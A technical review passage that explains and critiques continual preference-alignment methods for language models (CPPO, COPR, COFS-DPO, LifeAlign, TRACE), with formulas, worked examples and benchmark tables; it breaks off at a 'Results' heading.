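In the derivation, CPPO's retention penalty applies to prompts from the previous task. But CPPO is meant for developers who no longer have those prompts, so in the algorithm the model responds only to prompts from the current task. The penalty therefore doesn't cover the kind of prompt used in the previous task, and neither does the usual KL penalty.

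### Weighting two responses

The weights depend on how probable the response was and how much reward it earned, compared with the rest of the batch. A value counts as high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and low if it is at least that far below:

| Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised | The model already does this well |
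| High | Low | Raised | Lowered | A bad habit to unlearn |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered | A good answer the model rarely gives |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered | Probably noise |

Both weights are 1 for every other response. The simpler of CPPO's two variants uses a formula to set the raised and lowered weights, keeping them between 0.5 and 2.5. For a highly probable response, the learning weight is the difference between its probability and the average, divided by 0.85 standard deviations.

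If two responses both have probabilities 1.7 standard deviations above average, their learning weights are both $1.7/0.85 = 2$. If the first has a reward 1.36 standard deviations above average, its retention weight is $1.36/0.85 = 1.6$. If the second has a reward 1.19 standard deviations below average, the formula for low rewards gives it a retention weight of $2 - 1.19/0.85 = 0.6$.

Assuming that the good response has a positive advantage and the bad one a negative advantage, training therefore pushes the model twice as strongly as usual toward the good response and away from the bad one. The penalty for halving a token's probability would be about 0.77 in the good response and 0.29 in the bad one, so the model can move away from the bad response more easily.

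The second variant replaces the formula with a short optimisation for each batch, which searches for weights that follow the same pattern and stay close to 1. With a small GPT-2 model, the optimisation took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with about 400 seconds for generating the responses.

### CPPO's results on Reddit posts

Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The first task used posts from a forum about relationships, and the second used posts from 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking. The policy was a small GPT-2 model and the reward model was a larger GPT-2. Both learned the two tasks in order. To help the reward model retain what it had learned from the first task, the researchers used MAS (memory aware synapses), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for previous tasks. After the second task, the reward model agreed with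 people on 72.0% of comparisons between summaries of relationship posts, down from 74.4%. Without MAS, it agreed on 69.7%.

A separate reward model, trained on the preferences from both tasks, scored the summaries:

| Method | First task, just after learning it | Forgetting after the second task | Final score on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.63 | 0.08 | 2.61 |
| PPO, retrained on both tasks together | 2.63 | 0.06 | 2.67 |
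| Best other continual method | 2.86 | 0.03 | 2.85 |
| CPPO with formula weights | 3.02 | −0.16 | 3.10 |
| CPPO with learned weights | 3.18 | −0.16 | 3.21 |

CPPO's score on the first task rose while it learned the second. But most of its lead over PPO already existed after the first task, when there were no earlier preferences to forget. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO training was unstable and that CPPO also did better on three single-task tests. Much of the gain therefore comes from a better training algorithm, which also explains how CPPO could beat retraining on all the data.

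Fixing one weight at 1 shows how much CPPO depends on weighting each response. On the first task, CPPO scored 2.84 with the learning weight fixed, still above PPO, but 2.48 with the retention weight fixed, below PPO. It scored lowest, at 2.01, without the retention penalty but with the learning weights kept.

The scoring model may overrate these summaries, since it gave human-written ones 2.90, below CPPO's final score. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, CPPO finished at 0.179, compared with 0.188 for PPO and 0.200 for retraining. In a human evaluation of 100 posts, which used a larger GPT-2 as the policy, the average ratings were 4.37 for PPO, 4.73 for CPPO, 4.76 for ChatGPT and 4.90 for human summaries. CPPO's lead over PPO was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the evaluation did not measure forgetting.

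A longer test used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which covers 18 Reddit forums. Zhang and colleagues divided the forums into three groups, chosen so that a reward model trained on one group would perform poorly on the others. With Llama 7B, CPPO's final average was 0.890 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.874 for PPO and 0.879 for retraining. The standard deviations over three runs were above 0.04, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

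### COPR's target for ranked responses

COPR, short for continual optimal policy regularization, starts from the same formula as DPO for the best policy under a KL penalty. At stage $t$, it uses the previous stage's model, $\pi_{t-1}$, as the reference. DPO cancels the formula's unknown constant by comparing two responses. COPR instead looks only at the finite set $Y$ of responses that people have ranked for the prompt, and calculates each one's share of the probability within that set:

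$$P^*_t(y\mid Y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(a(y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(a(y')/\beta\big)}$$

The constant cancels here too, and $\beta$ again sets the strength of the KL penalty. COPR has no trained reward model, so it replaces the reward with a score $a(y)$ based on the response's rank. The first of its two main versions, *COPR* (2024), spaces the scores evenly and gives a pair +0.5 and −0.5. In the second, also titled *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each prompt and use it as the upper and lower limit of the scores. For a pair, this number averages one third.

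Suppose the previous model gives response $A$ 80% of the probability that the pair shares and $B$ 20%, but people now prefer $B$. With scores of ±0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the target multiplies $B$'s share by $e$ and $A$'s by $1/e$:

$$P^*(B) = \frac{0.2\,e}{0.2\,e + 0.8\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.65$$

Training then moves the model towards 65% for $B$. The 2024 version measures the distance from the target by KL divergence. The 2025 version uses the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the model's shares and those of the target shares, which is 1.03 at the start of this example. Zhang and colleagues made the change because KL divergence weights each response by the model's current probability, so a good answer that the model rarely gives would count for little.

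The fixed target is the main difference from DPO. If every label favours $B$, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, and replaying the same pair in later stages widens the gap further. COPR's loss is zero at the 65% target. The target only sets the relative probabilities within the ranked set, so training could make both responses less likely overall. COPR therefore adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the top-ranked response.

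### Staying close to earlier targets

When the next task arrives, COPR keeps 5% of the earlier examples and their target shares. It then trains on the new preferences under a constraint for each old task. The model's average distance from the old targets, measured on the stored examples, must not exceed its value at the start of the new task.

Suppose the first round brought $B$ to 60%, close to the target of 65%. If this were the only stored example, the allowed distance would be 0.012 on the squared measure. During the new task, a fall to 40% would raise the distance to 0.26, and a rise to 90% would raise it to 0.84. Both changes would violate the constraint, whereas DPO would count the rise to 90% as an improvement.

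A weight $\lambda_i$ enforces the constraint for old task $i$. The training loss, apart from a scaling factor, is

$$\mathcal{J}_t(\theta) + \sum_{i<t}\lambda_i\,\big(D_i(\theta) - d_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_t$ is the loss on the new preferences, $D_i$ is the current distance from the old targets, and $d_i$ is the allowed distance. After each training step, $\lambda_i$ rises if the distance is too large and falls if it is within the limit. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between old and new preferences.

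### The TIL-HF benchmark

The COPR paper introduces TIL-HF (task incremental learning for human feedback) to test the method. Llama 7B learned three tasks in order: answering questions from HH-RLHF helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. A separate scoring model for each task graded the outputs from 0 to 1, using 1,000 test examples. The baselines included supervised fine-tuning with various protections against forgetting, and preference methods such as DPO with 5% replay.

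The table shows scores at the end of the sequence. Forgetting is averaged over the first two tasks. The figures come from the 2025 paper, except those for the earlier version of COPR:

| Method | HH-RLHF | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no protection | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
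| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | 0.011 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR (2024) | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR (2025) | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

COPR performed nearly as well as retraining while using less computation. RRHF, whose ranking loss drops to zero once the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one, forgot less than COPR but ended with a much lower average score. The first version of COPR also forgot slightly more than DPO with replay, so its higher average score came from learning each task better.

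CPPO did worse than DPO with replay on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reward model, because MAS works less well when the whole task changes than when only the subject does. On the SHP forums, where the task stays the same, CPPO scored 0.890 and COPR 0.877. These CPPO scores are identical to those in the CPPO paper and vary widely between runs, so neither method is clearly better. LifeAlign, discussed in the next section, compares a later method with these.

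Removing parts of COPR shows that the constraint matters most:

| Version of COPR (2025) | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| No constraint on old tasks | 0.712 | 0.056 |
| Ordinary replay instead of the constraint | 0.752 | 0.025 |
| No fitting to the target shares | 0.733 | 0.044 |
| Fixed weight, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.759 | 0.028 |
| No fine-tuning on the top-ranked response | 0.772 | 0.017 |

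Ordinary replay recovers 0.040 of the 0.066 lost without protection, so most of the benefit comes from seeing old examples at all. The amount of replay made less difference. In the 2024 version, reducing it from 5% to 1% lowered the average from 0.774 to 0.764, although forgetting rose from 0.029 to 0.041.

The fixed targets also seem to keep the model's writing varied. Zhang and colleagues found that 66% of two-word sequences were distinct in COPR's responses, compared with 42% for DPO with replay and 69% for human writing. GPT-4 and human evaluators also preferred COPR's responses. But the human evaluators produced their scores by adjusting GPT-4's, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence.

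A separate preprint, *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), reports results on the same three tasks with only 1% replay. COPR scores 0.876 on film reviews there, compared with about 0.68 in the two main versions, and DPO's score differs by almost as much. Something in the training or scoring must have changed between the papers, and the effect is far larger than any difference between COPR and DPO, so scores can only be compared safely within one paper.

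### Task sequences and historical sequences

*CPPO* uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its motivating example. As the disease spread and immunity grew, government policies and public attitudes changed, and an assistant should have changed its answers accordingly. *COPR* similarly describes a chatbot that keeps up with current public opinion.

The CPPO and COPR experiments use task sequences, in which the prompts change from one stage to the next and the earlier preferences remain correct. For example, a good summary of a post about a relationship is still good after the model has learned to summarise posts about cooking. None of the benchmarks follows one population's preferences over time, so neither method was tested on a historical sequence, in which people return to the same questions and sometimes prefer a different answer.

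In a task sequence, the ideal model does well on every stage, so any loss on an earlier stage is harmful. A model trained on a historical sequence should lose some of its earlier behaviour, but an average score over all stages gives the old preferences as much credit as the new ones.

The 2024 version of COPR learned the three tasks in four different orders, and its final average stayed between 0.762 and 0.784. Forgetting varied more, from 0.006 to 0.049. A stable average is useful when a developer adds unrelated skills in no particular order. But when people's views on a question have reversed, the order determines which answer is current, and a method that ended with the same balance of answers in either order would lose the most important information in the data.

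The formal objectives have the same limitation. CPPO aims to maximise the total reward over all tasks, scoring each task's prompts with that task's reward model. COPR aims to stay close to the best policy for every stage so far. If the same question came up before and after a change in public opinion, either objective would favour a compromise between the old and new answers.

### How successful retention could preserve an outdated norm

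In an invented example, a health agency first advises people with an infection to isolate for ten days, and later for five. A model trained on preferences from the first period assigns "ten days" 90% of the two answers' combined probability. Judges in the second period prefer "five days".

COPR's target multiplies the odds of the new answer by $e^{2a/\beta}$, where $a$ is the size of its score. With $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, as before, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 0.82:1. The target for "five days" is therefore only 45%, so a model that matched it exactly would still assign more probability to the outdated advice. A second round on the same preference, starting from that model, would have a target of 86%. A smaller $\beta$ would speed this up, as would the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer.

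The stored examples are a bigger problem, because some may still have a target of mostly "ten days". As the model adopts the new advice, it moves away from those targets. If this violates the constraint, $\lambda_i$ rises until the old answers outweigh the new preference. A small revision could avoid violating the constraint, which applies to the average over all stored examples from a task. A broad change in norms would affect many of those examples, so the constraint would limit it most. As with other forms of replay, the developer would first have to remove or relabel the affected examples.

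CPPO could handle the same case better because it distinguishes between earlier behaviour that still earns a high reward and behaviour that no longer does. If its reward model has learned the new advice, "ten days" becomes a highly probable response with a low reward, so CPPO raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight.

This depends on the reward model's scores having changed, and CPPO has features that work against that. MAS protects the parameters that produced the old scores, whether or not people still agree with them. The derivation also assumes that the new reward model scores responses to old prompts about the same as the previous one did. That is reasonable for relationship posts and cooking posts, but not for responses affected by a revised norm.

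Reusing a model's own judgments could also carry old norms forward. In the separate COPR preprint, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a scoring component, trained it on the first group of SHP forums, and used it to rank responses for later groups. This worked about as well as human labels, with an average of 0.902 when the second group had no human labels and 0.897 when every group had them. If the groups were successive time periods instead of forums, the scorer would apply the first period's standards to the second, and the model would not learn how people's views had changed.

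Researchers could test these predictions with the existing benchmarks by training a model on HH-RLHF, reversing the labels on a known group of questions, training on the revised set with each method, and scoring the reversed and unaffected questions separately.

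## COFS-DPO and LifeAlign: keeping earlier preferences in adapters and memory

CPPO and COPR limit forgetting by restricting how much each round of training can change the model. COFS-DPO and LifeAlign let the model train more freely on a new task, then control how much of the result they combine with what it learned before.

Both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains an adapter that is added to each chosen weight matrix. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, these could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

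### A fast adapter and a slow one

COFS-DPO extends OFS-DPO (online fast-slow chasing DPO), which Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, modelled on competition between members of the same species. OFS-DPO trains two adapters on the same stream of preference pairs, with one learning at twice the rate of the other. Every five or ten steps, the program compares their DPO losses and swaps their roles if the slow adapter has the lower loss. At the end, the developer keeps the fast adapter.

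If $m_F$ and $m_S$ are the reward margins that the fast and slow adapters give a preference pair, their losses on that pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_F = -\log\sigma(m_F) - \alpha\log\sigma(m_F-m_S), \qquad \mathcal{L}_S = -\log\sigma(m_S) + \alpha\log\sigma(m_F-m_S)$$

The first term in each is the ordinary DPO loss. The second trains the fast adapter to extend its lead and the slow one to close the gap, so both terms push each adapter to widen its own margin.

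In ordinary DPO, the push to widen a margin $m$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The extra term adds $\alpha/2$ whenever the two adapters are level. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the value in most of the experiments, it adds 0.35 however well the model has already learned the pair. Qi and colleagues consider this an advantage because learning doesn't stall. But training also keeps pushing to widen the margin on pairs that need no more training, which LifeAlign is designed to avoid.

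The theoretical case for OFS-DPO concerns regret, here the average extra loss compared with the best fixed set of parameters. Qi and colleagues first derive an upper bound containing terms that one side minimises and the other maximises, which suggested the two competing adapters. They then prove that

$$R(T) \;\ge\; C - \Big[2-\tfrac{1}{T}+\big(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\big)\mathbb{1}_{FS}\Big]\,G\,d$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $G$ limits the size of the gradient, $d$ limits how far the parameters move, and $C$ is the same with or without the second adapter. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{FS}$ is 1 when there are two adapters, which lowers the right-hand side.

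This is a lower bound on regret, so reducing it doesn't show that regret falls. Regret can still be higher when its lower bound is smaller. The bound is lower here because the proof includes an extra allowance for the difference between the two adapters, which makes the bound looser.

The experiments give better support. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the preferred responses in the data. OFS-DPO won 57% of comparisons on film reviews, against 49% for DPO, and 23% on dialogue, against 19%. On Reddit summaries the figures were 22% and 19%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. OFS-DPO's win rate on film reviews fell to around 50% with $\alpha$ at zero, so two adapters seem to help little without the extra term.

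### Combining adapters from two domains

OFS-DPO has no protection against forgetting when the subject changes. COFS-DPO (cross-domain OFS-DPO) adds it by saving the fast adapter from each domain and blending the two:

$$\theta = \beta_1\theta_1^F + \beta_2\theta_2^F, \qquad 0<\beta_1,\beta_2<1$$

During training, the program sets aside a random sample of pairs from each domain. After training, it searches for the two coefficients that work best on both samples together. It needs only a small amount of old data because it has just these two numbers to choose. Results improved as the combined sample grew from 100 to 500 pairs and then levelled off.

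Qi and colleagues reused CPPO's test on Reddit summaries, with relationship posts first and other subjects second. A separate reward model again scored the summaries, on a scale with no fixed maximum. These are the results with adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Method | First task, just after learning it | First task at the end | Second task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | DPO | 5.75 | 5.77 | 4.79 |
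| GPT-2 small | CPPO | 5.06 | 5.41 | 4.63 |
| GPT-2 small | COFS-DPO | 5.76 | 6.40 | 5.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 5.81 | 5.82 | 5.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | CPPO | 5.12 | 5.45 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | COFS-DPO | 5.87 | 7.29 | 7.09 |

Qi and colleagues describe this as superior memory retention, but no method lost performance on the first task. Even plain DPO ended with a slightly higher score on it. The two tasks are similar enough that learning one helps with the other, so the test measures that benefit more than resistance to forgetting.

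It's also unclear why blending helped so much. The coefficients don't have to add up to one, so the blend can move the model further from its starting point than either adapter does. According to the published algorithm, the second pair of adapters also starts from the first fast adapter, so it already contains that adapter's changes. The gain may come partly from a larger step in a direction that raises reward on both tasks. Qi and colleagues don't report the chosen coefficients or the second adapter's own score, either of which would help settle this. The reward model's scores may also exaggerate the improvement for GPT-2, whose overlap with human summaries of relationship posts rose only from 0.230 under DPO to 0.234.

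### How LifeAlign weights each pair

LifeAlign handles a longer sequence of tasks with one adapter, which it updates after each task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, start from the observation that replaying old pairs with the DPO loss keeps pressing on preferences the model has already mastered, and that this pressure can itself cause drift. Their focalized preference loss multiplies the DPO loss by a weight:

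$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\log\sigma(r)$$

Here $r$ is the pair's reward margin. The weight is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the wrong response and close to 0 when it strongly favours the right one. Because the weight itself changes with $r$, the force on the model is not simply DPO's force times the weight. Differentiating the loss gives the last column:

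| Reward margin | Weight on the pair | Push on the margin, compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong response favoured) | 0.78 | 122% |
| 0 (no change from the reference model) | 0.25 | 60% |
| 2 (right response favoured) | 0.01 | 4% |

Li and colleagues say the weight stays close to 1 whenever the margin is zero or below, but at zero it is only a quarter. A pair the model has never seen therefore changes the model less than it would in DPO, though far more than a well-learned pair does.

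LifeAlign trains on the new pairs together with a buffer of old ones. After each task, it adds a random 20% of that task's pairs to the buffer and drops the oldest pairs if the buffer is full.

### From a training update to long-term memory

When training on a task ends, LifeAlign treats the change in the adapter as a short-term memory and edits it before making it permanent. It first removes what it assumes is noise. Singular value decomposition splits the update into a sum of $n$ simple patterns with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_n$, strongest first. LifeAlign keeps the first $j$ patterns, where $j$ is the smallest number that reaches 90% of the squared total:

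$$s_1^2+\cdots+s_j^2 \;\ge\; 0.9\,\big(s_1^2+\cdots+s_n^2\big)$$

It then writes the cleaned update as one long list of numbers, $u'$, and compares it with the stored updates from earlier tasks. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span those earlier updates, the overlap is $p$. LifeAlign shrinks the overlap, leaves the rest alone, and adds the result to the long-term adapter $M$:

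$$p = VV^{\top}u', \qquad u_t = (u'-p)+\lambda p, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1}+u_t$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$. A real update has millions of numbers, but one with four is enough to show the steps. Suppose the first task changed an adapter matrix by (3, 4, 0, 0), reading along its two rows, and LifeAlign has now trained on a second task:

| Step | Numbers in the matrix |
|---|---|
| Raw update from the second task | 3, 0, 0, 1 |
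| After removing noise | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Overlap with the first task's update | 1.08, 1.44, 0, 0 |
| After halving the overlap | 2.46, −0.72, 0, 0 |
| Both tasks' changes in long-term memory | 5.46, 3.28, 0, 0 |

The raw update has two patterns with strengths of 3 and 1. The stronger one accounts for 9/10 of the squared total, which is just enough to drop the weaker one. The second update then moves the adapter half as far in the first task's direction as training alone would have moved it.

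Li and colleagues call the overlap the conflicting part, but the formula treats positive and negative overlap the same way. In this example the overlap is positive, meaning the second update partly agrees with the first, and LifeAlign still halves it. LifeAlign also processes each adapter's two thin matrices separately, but the change in the model's weights depends on their product. Updates that don't overlap in the thin matrices can therefore still interfere with each other in the model.

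### Results on a sequence of six tasks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on six datasets in this order: Capybara-Preferences (following instructions), HC3 (matching human experts' answers), the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF, and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). For each task, they ran supervised fine-tuning and then preference training.

DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers against a reference answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which the published tables convert to percentages. Li and colleagues (2025), in the extended *LifeAlign* preprint, give a score for each task, which makes it possible to separate the last task from the five before it:

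| Method | First five tasks, just after learning each | First five tasks at the end | Last task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeAlign | 52.9 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 57.4 |
| Replay | 52.6 | 45.9 | 64.9 | 49.1 |
| O-LoRA | 64.6 | 46.3 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| EWC | 56.2 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 |
| CPPO | 51.7 | 41.5 | 68.9 | 46.1 |
| GEM | 51.0 | 40.5 | 68.2 | 45.1 |
| L2P | 31.9 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
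| Separate model for each task | 51.9 | – | 69.5 | 54.8 |
| One model trained on all tasks together | – | 54.7 | 68.6 | 57.0 |

O-LoRA keeps the adapters for different tasks orthogonal to one another, GEM corrects gradients that would increase the loss on stored examples, and L2P learns a set of short prompts without updating the model's weights. The comparison doesn't include COPR or COFS-DPO.

LifeAlign, replay and CPPO scored about the same just after learning each task, so LifeAlign's lead on the first five tasks comes from forgetting less. O-LoRA's first figure is oddly high, far above what a separate model achieved on each task. EWC finished ahead of LifeAlign on HH-RLHF harmlessness, 61.8 to 54.4, but did very badly on HC3.

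Removing each part of LifeAlign shows that the editing of updates matters more than the new loss:

| Version | Average at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 49.1 | 7.0 |
| New loss only | 51.8 | 4.5 |
| Edited updates only | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Both | 57.4 | −1.3 |

This test removes the noise filter and the overlap step together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Li and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time and found the best results with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the noise threshold at 90%. Their explanation of $\lambda$ seems backwards, since by their formula a low value protects earlier updates most. It would also help to know how large the overlaps were, because six tasks leave at most five earlier directions in a space with millions of dimensions, where unrelated updates would hardly overlap.

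LifeAlign's advantage over ordinary replay was 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and only 0.7 with Mistral 7B. With Mistral, LifeAlign also lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the 0.7-point advantage could be chance. With the tasks in reverse order, LifeAlign on Qwen again improved slightly on earlier tasks, while replay lost 3.4 points and CPPO 5.6.

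### Costs and assumptions

Adapters take little storage. One with 84 million parameters, the size Bhandari and colleagues used, takes about 170 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each method saves about one per task. Both methods also need some of people's old preference pairs, and keeping those may be harder to justify under privacy rules. Li and colleagues list a version without replay as future work, along with reducing computation. OFS-DPO has to train two adapters to keep one, and the search for coefficients in COFS-DPO would get harder with each added domain.

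Both methods also require clear boundaries between tasks, because they save or merge an update when a task ends. Separate datasets provide these boundaries, but what users want may change gradually over a year. A developer could impose a boundary every month, but each update would then mix old and new preferences. The experiments also used two tasks for COFS-DPO and six for LifeAlign, which is few compared with years of monthly updates. As updates accumulate, LifeAlign would shrink movement in more directions, which might eventually make new preferences hard to learn.

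The scores depend on automated judges, and neither study checked its main results with human raters. LifeAlign's judge and word-overlap measures also compare each answer with a fixed reference. If that reference were out of date, an updated model would lose points for giving the correct answer.

### Removing a preference that has become wrong

Neither study includes a task that reverses an earlier one, as the health agency did when it changed its advice from ten days of isolation to five. Suppose LifeAlign learned the old advice from 100 preference pairs, kept 20 in its buffer, and now trains on 100 pairs with the new advice as the preferred response.

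As the model adopts the new answer, the margin on the 20 old pairs becomes negative and their weight rises, whether the model has rightly abandoned the old preference or forgotten it. The best fit to these 120 pairs gives the new advice an 83% preference with DPO, but only about 65% with LifeAlign's loss. The stored pairs therefore limit the shift to the new advice more than they would in ordinary replay.

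LifeAlign's overlap step adds to the problem. Suppose reversing the advice meant exactly undoing the first task's update. The whole new update would then lie in an old direction, and LifeAlign would halve it. Half of the outdated change would remain in the adapter, and a quarter would remain after a second round of the same training.

COFS-DPO offers less precise control. If the samples from two domains contradict each other, it chooses the coefficients that give the best-scoring compromise on those samples, so the balance depends on how many pairs the developer kept from each domain. Lowering $\beta_1$ weakens everything the first adapter learned, including preferences that still hold. Even removing that adapter might not remove the old advice if the second adapter's training started from it.

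A developer could delete the outdated pairs from LifeAlign's buffer and switch off the overlap step for that update. LifeAlign also stores each task's final update, so the developer could subtract one of these from the adapter. However, this would remove the whole task, and later updates were trained with the subtracted update in place. Removing only the outdated advice requires going back to the preference pairs, as TRACE does.

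## TRACE: revising old preference data when the guidelines change

When a developer revises its guidelines, the model it has already trained keeps following the old ones. Having people relabel all the preference data is slow and expensive, and annotators often interpret new guidelines inconsistently. *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a stronger model check the old preference pairs against the new guidelines, then training the existing model on the result.

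TRACE stands for "triage and re-align by alignment conflict evaluation". Unlike NS-DPO, it does not use a preference pair's age, and unlike LifeAlign, it protects earlier preferences only where the new guidelines still allow them. It requires the original preference data, which a company building on someone else's model may not have.

### Sorting three old pairs

The judge, GPT-4o in the experiments, decides separately whether each response in a pair complies with the new guidelines. Both responses can violate them, so the rejected response isn't necessarily compliant when the preferred one no longer is.

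Suppose a developer's old rule told the model always to refer people with health questions to a doctor, and the new rule tells it to give general information first. Here are three invented pairs:

| Question | Old preferred response | Old rejected response | Which comply with the new rule | What TRACE does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I ease a mild headache? | "Please ask a doctor." | "Rest and a glass of water often help." | Only the rejected one | Reverses the preference |
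| Why do I sneeze every spring? | "Please ask a doctor." | "I can't discuss health." | Neither | Makes both less likely |
| How much sleep do adults need? | "Most need at least seven hours. Ask a doctor if you sleep badly." | "Most need at least seven hours." | Both | Keeps the model's current behaviour |

TRACE keeps a pair whenever the old preferred response still complies, even if the other response also complies. The new rule gives no reason to prefer either answer about sleep, but the model will keep adding the referral because it learned to under the old rule.

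### Weighting the conflicts

The headache and sneezing pairs conflict with the new rule. TRACE weights each conflict by how much training on it should help the model follow the new guidelines overall. It first assembles a reference batch of kept pairs, reversed pairs and pairs with two unacceptable responses, about a third of each. (The published settings use 100 pairs.) It then calculates $g_J$, the gradient of the loss on this batch, and $g_i$, the gradient for each conflict:

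$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\ g_J\cdot g_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ g_J\cdot g_k)}$$

The dot product $g_J\cdot g_i$ is positive when training on the pair would move the parameters in broadly the same direction as training on the batch. If it is 3 for the headache pair and 1 for the sneezing pair, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A pair with a negative dot product gets a weight of zero. A more exact estimate would account for the curvature of the loss, but calculating it is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so TRACE assumes the curvature is the same in every direction.

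If both responses in a pair are unacceptable, the pair has no preferred answer, so TRACE takes a compliant response at random from another pair. This could match the question about sneezing with the answer about sleep, and the batch gradient would then partly push the model towards an irrelevant answer.

### The combined loss

Let $A$ be the old preferred response, $B$ the old rejected one, and $s_\theta$ the DPO score, with the model from before the revision as the reference. The losses for the two kinds of conflict are

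$$\ell_{\mathrm{reverse}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,B)-s_\theta(x,A)\big)$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{suppress}} = -\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(x,A)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(x,B)\big)$$

and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRACE}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{conflicts}} w_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \alpha\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{kept}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)\big]$$

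The first loss is DPO with the labels swapped. Sen Sharma and colleagues call it IPO, but their formula is DPO's. The second, negative preference optimization, falls as the model becomes less likely than before to give either response. The KL term keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the kept pairs, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1 in the published settings. Because this term doesn't cover the conflicting pairs, it interferes with the revision less directly than a penalty on every prompt would.

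With the published setting of $\beta = 0.3$, the loss on the headache pair starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.51 if the model doubles the probability of the general information and halves that of the bare referral. The loss on the sneezing pair falls from 1.39 to 1.19 if the model halves the probability of both responses. However, this loss doesn't favour any particular replacement, so the model could move to a useful answer about pollen or to a different refusal. The developer can optionally have a stronger model write a compliant answer, which TRACE then trains the model to prefer to the old preferred response.

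The method has changed since the first preprint, *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, November 2025). That version weighted only the pairs with two unacceptable responses, and the weights could be negative. Training increases a loss when its weight is negative, so it would have encouraged some responses that broke the new guidelines. The latest version weights both kinds of conflict and replaces negative weights with zero. The earlier algorithm also suppressed only the old preferred response, although its formula suppressed both responses. The current algorithm suppresses both.

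### Two revised sets of guidelines

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. One test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The old guidelines listed 19 kinds of harm for the model to avoid. The new ones ranked these in four tiers and allowed exceptions for cases like educational or therapeutic content. They also added requirements, such as acknowledging uncertainty and considering different cultural perspectives. In one example, a user asks for help with severe anxiety. The old model declines and suggests a professional, while the revised one also describes breathing exercises and suggests talking to friends.

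For the other test, they built SynthValueBench from 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, keeping 10,000 for testing. GPT-4o wrote one response to each prompt that followed the old guidelines and one that broke them. The researchers checked 500 random pairs by hand. The revision left the rules on financial crime and copyright unchanged. It replaced a rule against personal attacks with an instruction to give sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asks for it. It also extended a rule against specific medical advice to require the model to refuse to discuss alternative medicine.

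The TRACE paper compares its method with two main baselines. DPO-Gold, the upper bound, is a model trained with DPO on pairs relabelled under the new guidelines. U2A (unlearning to align) suppresses unwanted responses, giving more weight to those whose removal should help most, but doesn't reverse any preferences.

### Results

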